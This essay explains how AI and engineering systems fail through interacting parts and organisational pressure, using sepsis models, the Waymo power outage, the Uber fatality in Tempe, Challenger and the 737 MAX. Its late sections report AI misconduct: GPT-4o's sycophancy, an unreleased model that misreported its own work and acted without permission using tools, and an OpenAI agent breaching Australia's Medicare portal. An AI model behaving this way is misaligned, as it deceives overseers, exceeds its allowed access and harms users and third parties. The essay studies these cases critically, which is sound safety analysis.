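Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. The first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it partly detected that a doctor already suspected an infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits in four American health systems, and it did better than the old one in all four.

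A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in other outside tests. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 and the second scored 0.82 to 0.92. The next table gives the second version's results with the alert level at each site set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

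| Health system | Patients who get sepsis | Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | Alerted patients who get sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

With the first version, 7 to 14 percent of alerted patients had sepsis, so the share has roughly doubled. It is still low because, by Bayes' rule, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones when few patients have sepsis. MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate among patients without sepsis, but its alerts were less often true than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. With Oregon's patients and MetroHealth's error rates, about half the alerts would be true. When the second version caught a case, it typically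 did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the first relevant test or treatment.

These figures count each patient once, but staff see repeated scores. If every score above the threshold produced an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

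The model's score also depends on which patients a hospital counts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version at nine hospitals around Boston. The model scored 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart. At an alert threshold that caught 82 percent of cases, 11 percent of alerted patients had sepsis.

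Many hospitals still use the first version. In August 2025, Epic reported more than 100 organisations using it and 95 using the second.

### Nurses between the model and the doctor

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using its own model, Sepsis Watch, in 2018. The hospital had a nurse from its rapid response team watch the scores on a tablet instead of sending them to the emergency doctors as pop-ups. The nurse read the records of high-risk patients and telephoned the doctor in charge when a patient seemed to have sepsis.

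A nurse who screens sepsis alerts before they reach the doctor can considerably raise the share that are true. If 20 of 100 alerts are true, and the nurse passes on 80 percent of the true ones and 25 percent of the false ones, the doctor gets 36 calls, of which 16 (44 percent) are about real sepsis. However, the screening takes up the nurse's time, and she wrongly sets aside four real cases.

The calls also took skill unrelated to the model. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the project, found that nurses had to work out when busy doctors could talk and how to question their judgement without offending them, since nurses did not usually tell doctors what to look for. Elish and Watkins called this "repair work" because the new technology had disrupted how the staff dealt with each other, and the nurses had to mend it.

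Researchers have since tested the model on 205,005 emergency visits at Summa Health, a group of community hospitals in Ohio. It scored between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites, so it seems to work well at other hospitals. The test did not include the nurses and their phone calls, and a hospital that wants Duke's results would have to arrange those itself.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Workplace conditions can prevent a model from producing any output. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a Google model to look for diabetic eye disease. The nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken properly, and the system rejected 21 percent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. It was designed to be cautious, since a guess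 from a bad photograph could miss disease. But under the rules, patients whose images were rejected were referred to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses warned patients about this, and some patients decided not to take part. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

The model later performed well in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7 percent for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients seen between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme referred 31.5 percent of the patients, and an unreadable photograph was still a reason for referral. A retina specialist checked every image as a precaution, so the programme had not yet reduced the number of images specialists had to read.

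## How parts that each work can fail together

In the Thai clinics, a cautious model and a referral rule could together send people with healthy eyes on long journeys, although both worked as intended. Safety engineers claim more generally that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people should expect accidents in systems whose parts affect each other in unplanned ways and are *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Leveson reached a similar view through her work on software. Kroll and colleagues, who summarise both for AI developers, explain that Perrow called such failures normal because the system was always capable of them. Designers who had foreseen them would probably have changed the design. Perrow thought some of these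 accidents were unavoidable, but Leveson thinks designers can prevent many of them by controlling how the parts interact.

Kroll and colleagues classify robustness as a property of a single component. Safety, by contrast, is *emergent*, meaning it depends on how the components interact, so nobody can determine it by examining them one at a time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and tow-truck operators spent hours removing them.

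Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in uncertain cases, a car sometimes sent Waymo's remote staff, who advise cars without steering them, a request for confirmation. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

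*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were about 1,000 cars in the city, so some must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's responses on its hotline for emergency crews, so it was harder to get help with a stopped car just when more cars were stopping.

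### A queue that outgrows its staff

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. On an ordinary day 30 requests arrive each minute, and cars hardly wait. In a power cut the number doubles to 60. The backlog then grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. At 40 a minute, a new request has to wait 15 minutes for those 600 to clear, even though the staff still answer each request in 30 seconds.

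A waiting car sends no further requests, so the total falls as cars stop, and the backlog eventually levels off. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each send requests at the same rate while moving, this happens when about 333 cars are waiting, because the other 667 send the 40 requests a minute that the staff can handle. A third of the fleet is then stopped at any moment, and each request takes about eight minutes. Real streets may be worse, since a stopped car can block others that then need help too.

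Waymo (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At 30 seconds per request, they could answer each car only about once every 21 minutes. That may be enough when cars need help at different times for different reasons, but in a power cut many need help at once. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) found that response times vary significantly between companies.

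In Jackson's terms, the specification was that a car needing confirmation sends a request and waits, and the domain assumption was that somebody answers soon. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller power cuts. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much newer, and the assumption failed when a larger power cut affected a larger fleet. Repeated tests with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem.

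### Whether anything failed

Waymo's explanation came three days after the power cut. Before that, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, considered that possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, along with two others: that the cars had rejected the advice they received, and that Waymo had no good way of sorting requests when there were too many. Waymo's account fits the last one best. Smith had also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Someone has to free the cars in the right order to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

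Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", which is still a failure and so complicates Perrow's and Leveson's claim. If Waymo had required its remote team to answer every request within a minute, even in a city-wide emergency, then the team as a whole failed to meet its specification. Whether "no component failed" is true therefore depends on what counts as a component and what its written specification required.

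The claim is still useful as advice on where to look. Each remote staff member could answer promptly, and each car could cross a dark traffic signal, so testing them separately would have found nothing wrong. But power cuts are common in California, and an engineer who had treated the remote staff as part of the system could have predicted the problem with the arithmetic above. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

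Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the hearing that the company can now inform its whole fleet of a regional power outage, so that cars do not need to contact remote staff at dark signals. In the example, halving the requests would remove the backlog without hiring anyone. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems. Contacting remote staff less often gives up some of the checking that Waymo had added for safety. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the staff prevented mistakes, and Waymo did not give a figure for this in its account.

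### A good crash record and a freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars blocking Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to work on the problem. After the ban, it stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

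These incidents may have been ordinary mistakes by the driving software rather than working parts failing together. They matter here because Waymo also has a very good crash record. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same reduction as 82%. Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

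An independent study over about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed far less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

The record and the ban are compatible, partly because they concern different events. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they did not add to the crash count. But a car among construction workers is a hazard even when nobody gets hurt, and the regulator acted on that hazard.

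A rare danger also barely changes an average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's cars meet a construction closure once every 100,000 miles and injure someone at one closure in a hundred. No road crew would accept that risk, but over 271 million miles it would add only 27 injury crashes to the 185, and Waymo could still report 79 percent fewer than human drivers. The average may also be a poor measure of safety on freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the cars had used freeways in only five of Waymo's 13 areas, so most of the miles probably come from other roads. Safety can also vary by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the independent study's result.

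Waymo's crash rate leaves out harm to people who were not in a crash. It would have been the same if a patient in the delayed ambulance had died. A rate per mile also treats each mile as independent, although a thousand cars with the same software can all run into trouble in the same hour. An earthquake could block far more streets than the power cut did, at a time when more people need ambulances. There have been too few such days to show how the fleet would cope.

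Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, uses a thought experiment to argue that fewer deaths are not enough. In it, driverless cars replace all human drivers in the United States and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, killed by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman thinks the public would reject this. He proposes that driverless cars should have to meet several minimum conditions at once, so that doing well on one could not make up for failing another. They should do no worse than human drivers on average, and they should not shift risk onto pedestrians or break traffic rules without good reason.

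One objection is that such conditions can lead to more deaths. If a regulator keeps cars off the road for a failure that rarely injures anyone, some passengers will go back to human drivers, who crash more often. Koopman accepts that a lower average rate matters and does not ask for perfection on the other conditions, but his argument is partly about what people will tolerate, which is different from what harms them least. California's order limited this risk by applying only to freeways, so Waymo's cars still drive on city streets. Waymo can return to freeways when it shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

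### The Tempe crash

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved several safeguards, each weaker because somebody relied on another. On the evening of 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car's human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

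The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
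|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
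| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle, the goal was usually to continue along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it never used the woman's several seconds of steady walking across the road to predict that she would keep walking.

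Uber's engineers had also given pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing. The software could predict a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it went on classifying her as a pedestrian. (The NTSB's report is not quite consistent here. One passage attributes the wrong classification itself to the missing crosswalk, while two others describe software that could recognise pedestrians elsewhere but did not give them the goal of crossing.)

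People in other parts of the company knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians during tests. Uber's cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, past a median with a brick pattern that looked like a path, beside signs telling people not to cross.

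### How the safeguards depended on each other

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

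The design therefore depended on the operator. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also cited research finding that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when they are rare, much as Bainbridge had argued about human backups.

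One of two other safeguards Uber had removed was the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems, though each useful, could have caused trouble together. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

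The other safeguard was a second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while a colleague recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars, and installed a tablet to make recording easier. The operator now sometimes had to look away from the road and had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching it. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash.

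Engineers often estimate the risk of a system by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards. If the software misses one hazard in 100 and an attentive operator independently misses one in ten, both miss one hazard in 1,000. But an operator who looks away 34 percent of the time, as Vasquez did, misses about 41 percent of hazards, so both miss about one in 250. The calculation also relies on the optimistic assumption that she looks away at random. If she looks away because the software has driven well for weeks, better software may make her less attentive.

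The Tempe crash only partly fits the pattern of an accident without component failure. The software reported no faults, and in the last second it handled braking as Uber had designed it to. But it failed to recognise a person, and Vasquez, the safety driver, broke a company rule against using phones.

Better software would probably have helped, too. After the crash, Uber changed the program to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash without the operator's help. That supports technical work on the model, although the engineers had to know how people cross roads in Tempe before they could write the right program. Uber also dropped the one-second delay and brought back the second operator. It resolved the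 conflict between the two braking systems, which it could have done before the crash, by moving its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak supervision of such tests, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

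Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the nurses at Duke, had coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this pattern before the crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, a person who had limited control over it, usually whoever was nearest at the time, absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

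The term fits Tempe only in part, because Vasquez was not blameless. She could have prevented the death by doing her job. But she had no say in the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the removal of the second operator, and these choices made her attention the last safeguard against hitting a pedestrian. Her conviction may persuade other operators to put their phones away, but it puts little pressure on companies to stop relying on one person's attention.

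## How pressure inside an organisation weakens its safeguards

Safeguards often weaken through decisions that look reasonable to people who are short of time or money. Uber, for example, took the second operator out of its test cars so it could run more cars. For several months there were no fatal crashes, so managers had no obvious sign that they had given up anything important.

### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

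In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if costs rise too far, staff cannot cope if the workload grows too heavy, and people lose control of a dangerous process if they drop too many precautions.

Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people try small variations. They tend to keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both tendencies keep cost and workload within their limits but move the work closer to the limit of safe operation. Managers see costs in the accounts and staff feel the workload every day, but a missing precaution usually has no visible effect until something else goes wrong.

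Suppose one release of a product in 50 contains a serious fault, and a ten-day review would catch every such fault. Under pressure, the company cuts the review to five days and misses half the faults. It still has an 89 percent chance of getting through its next 12 releases without harm. If it does, its managers will probably conclude that five days are enough. If another safeguard catches nine in ten of the faults that the review misses, the chance rises to 99 percent. The extra safeguard makes the product safer, but it also makes staff less likely to notice that the review has got worse.

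Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Other managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge and put the crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure had changed. Each department could judge its own decision but not how the decisions combined. By then one person's ordinary lapse could sink the ship, and Rasmussen thinks that without that lapse, another would probably have sunk it later.

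He also distrusts explanations of accidents that only identify who broke a rule. Civil servants can go on strike by following every rule to the letter, because normal work involves breaking some of them. Investigators can therefore find someone who broke a rule after almost any accident.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation makes the account more precise, but it cannot show how often real organisations behave this way. Rasmussen's own evidence came largely from court reports on disasters, including Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl.

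### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen described how work moves towards the boundary, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people's idea of where the boundary lies can move too. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The shuttle's booster rockets, made by the company Morton Thiokol, had rubber seals called O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. According to the design, gas should not have damaged them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost another shuttle, traces what happened when it did:

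1. Engineers analysed the first damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA went on flying.
2. When the damage recurred, they took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. Each time worse damage did no harm, they widened the range they would accept.
3. Flights without damage came in between, which made the problem look less serious.
4. NASA lowered the joint's risk rating on the assumption that a backup O-ring would hold if the main one failed. In the month before the launch, it closed the problem in its tracking system.

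Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She had chosen the case because she expected misconduct, but she found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

Engineers had a warning a year earlier, in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights and hot gas reached the backup O-ring. They realised they needed data on how the seals behaved in the cold, but the work got low priority, partly because such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

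On the evening before Challenger's launch, cold weather was forecast. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and 34 people discussed this by telephone. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe, and they had no data because nobody had done the tests. Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it, voted without the engineers and dropped the objection. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke, and Challenger launched the next day at 36°F (2°C).

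All 24 earlier flights had come back, but that was weak support for the managers, because even a shuttle that failed once in every 20 launches would have a 29 percent chance of 24 successes in a row. None of those flights had launched in such cold, so this launch was also a case of distribution shift.

NASA had a formal review before each launch, a safety office and an outside safety panel. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why none of them stopped NASA from gradually accepting the damage. The reviewers relied on analysis from the same project teams that had judged it acceptable. The safety office got its money and authority from the organisation it was meant to check, and it lost staff while the number of flights rose. The panel was independent, but it inspected rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers considered serious.

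In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted damaged O-rings before the Challenger accident. The board that investigated Columbia found the same organisational causes in both accidents, but its finding is not an independent check on Vaughan's theory because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of the chapter that compares them.

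### Six lessons, and the Boeing 737 MAX

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons for AI developers from Challenger and other disasters. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC is the measure on which the sepsis models scored between 0.47 and 0.92. Kroll and colleagues argue that no such score makes up for weaknesses in the organisation around a model.

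| Lesson | Example from a disaster | How it appears in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations perceive risk poorly | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which its seals were safe | Staff treat benchmark results as safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Boeing played down new software on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Soviet leaders demanded faster construction of nuclear plants before Chernobyl | Companies talk of an "AI race" and ship test versions that others build on |
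| Bad news does not travel | Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model after a stress test found a weakness | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed interacted badly | Developers rely on filters and model certificates |
| Organisations pass responsibility down | Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver | Suppliers leave the blame with the "human in the loop" |

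The Boeing 737 MAX shows how incentives can undermine a safeguard. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the new aircraft without costly simulator training. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the regulator required such training. The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The regulator might have required the training if it had seen MCAS as an important change, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

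As Kroll and colleagues describe, Boeing also told regulators that MCAS had already worked well on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the tanker's version used two sensors, while the airliner's relied on one. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS repeatedly force the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

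This could happen without anyone at Boeing wanting a dangerous aircraft. Engineers had a reason to call MCAS a minor change, because calling it major would have put the sales terms at risk and made their colleagues' work harder. The tanker's record was genuine, but the tanker had different equipment, and the people who could have pointed this out had a reason not to.

### What a collection of disasters can prove

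Kroll and colleagues chose their cases knowing how each had ended. The records of a failed organisation will contain deadlines, ignored memos and budget cuts, but so would the records of many organisations that never have a disaster.

Suppose that 80 of 100 organisations work under constant deadline pressure, and that five of the 100 have a disaster, all of them among the 80. The disaster rate among pressured organisations is then one in 16, only slightly higher than the overall rate of one in 20. Even if pressure made no difference, all five disasters would fall among the 80 about a third of the time. A collection of disasters covers only the five organisations that had one, so a reader cannot calculate these figures from it. The categories are also loose. Kroll and colleagues, for example, use Chernobyl to illustrate three of their six lessons.

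The cases are evidence of how a safeguard can fail. The records of the Challenger decision show who objected, what NASA asked of them and why they gave way, and the same could happen in another organisation with a similar structure. But the cases can't show how likely that is, which of the six weaknesses matters most, or whether a given remedy would have prevented an accident. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, writing that a lack of accidents never proves that a precaution works and that hardly anyone has studied whether documenting AI models makes systems safer.

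### A flattering chatbot and a cancelled release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how its model became more flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked useful on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

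Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and most of the evidence from a small user trial was favourable. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release was complete on 25 April, the problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April.

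OpenAI's testers were in a similar position to Thiokol's engineers. They had an expert's worry but no measurements, while their colleagues had figures that suggested otherwise. Those figures were not fully independent evidence, because the trial used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well. The comparison with Challenger is limited, because OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or pressure to save money, and the company could undo its mistake within days.

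OpenAI then changed its rules for releases. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. It promised to treat deception and false statements as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some users try new versions early.

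Test results stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for the Wall Street Journal, calls this a rare step for a major developer. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

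This counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. It also fits OpenAI's 2025 promise, since deception was now a reason to stop a launch. But the promise may not have been the cause. Zeff notes that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems out of control, so a bad release would have been unusually damaging to the company. In Rasmussen's terms, such publicity counteracts the pressure to cut costs, and its effect may fade when the publicity does. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

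The case also shows that model tests contribute evidence to an organisation's safeguards. Thiokol's engineers had no measurements of cold seals, but Jain's team could point to two results worse than the previous model's. But comparing each model with the last is a weak standard over the long run. If a company let each model fail one percentage point more often than the last, the failure rate could rise by ten points over ten releases without any single step looking alarming. A fixed limit would prevent this kind of normalisation, as long as nobody raised it.

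### The breach of an Australian health portal

People outside a company can protect themselves from a problem only if they know about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in November 2026 (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

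The delay of about three months may have happened because people inside the company were slow to pass on bad news, or because the company was slow to discover what its agent had done or to work out whose system was affected. The dates alone do not show which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, the people who ran the portal lost months in which they could have looked for damage and closed the gap.

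### Critics, launch limits and protected reports

Kroll and colleagues recommend giving some people the job of questioning safety claims and looking for ways a system could fail, but they also explain why this often doesn't work. In experiments, a person who plays devil's advocate has little effect if the others know it is only a role. A real critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. Thiokol's engineers had the information but no power over the decision, because only their managers could vote on it.

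An organisation can give critics power by agreeing on limits before anyone knows the results. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundary of safe operation visible to those who work near it, and a written launch limit does roughly that. Large internet companies already set a similar limit on breakdowns, called an *error budget*. For example, a service that promises to work 99.9 percent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can hold back new features without having to argue the case again. Senior managers can still overrule them but must justify it afterwards.

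Error budgets work partly because a breakdown is easy to measure and costs the company money. Flattery by a chatbot is harder to measure, and users may like it. Kroll and colleagues expect that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure to protect it will have to come from outside the company, for instance from regulators.

Aviation and medicine have systems that let staff report dangers without being punished. AI companies could adopt these, but a report helps only if somebody acts on it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. People also report only what seems abnormal to them. After years of seeing damaged O-rings, many at NASA no longer thought the damage needed reporting.

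Kroll and colleagues warn against treating such practices as a kit, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. NASA's experience after Challenger supports the warning. A presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but Vaughan reports that the safety staff at each space centre still answered to that centre's director and got their funding from the activities they were checking. Other improvements took effect, but later budget decisions undid some of them.

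### Outside auditors

An outside auditor does not depend on the company's managers for promotion and can compare one company with another. NASA's safety panel was independent, but that was not enough, because it visited too rarely and saw too little. Auditors of an AI company would need to choose what to examine, talk to staff without a manager present and see results that the company considers unimportant. They would also need someone to act on their findings. In 1985 NASA's panel told the agency to stop treating the shuttle as a proven vehicle, but the agency continued to treat it as one.

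The United States is about to try outside audits on a larger scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the companies hire the auditors, an auditor who wants to keep a client may have some of the same difficulties as NASA's safety office. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start work before then may have to judge each company by its own rules.

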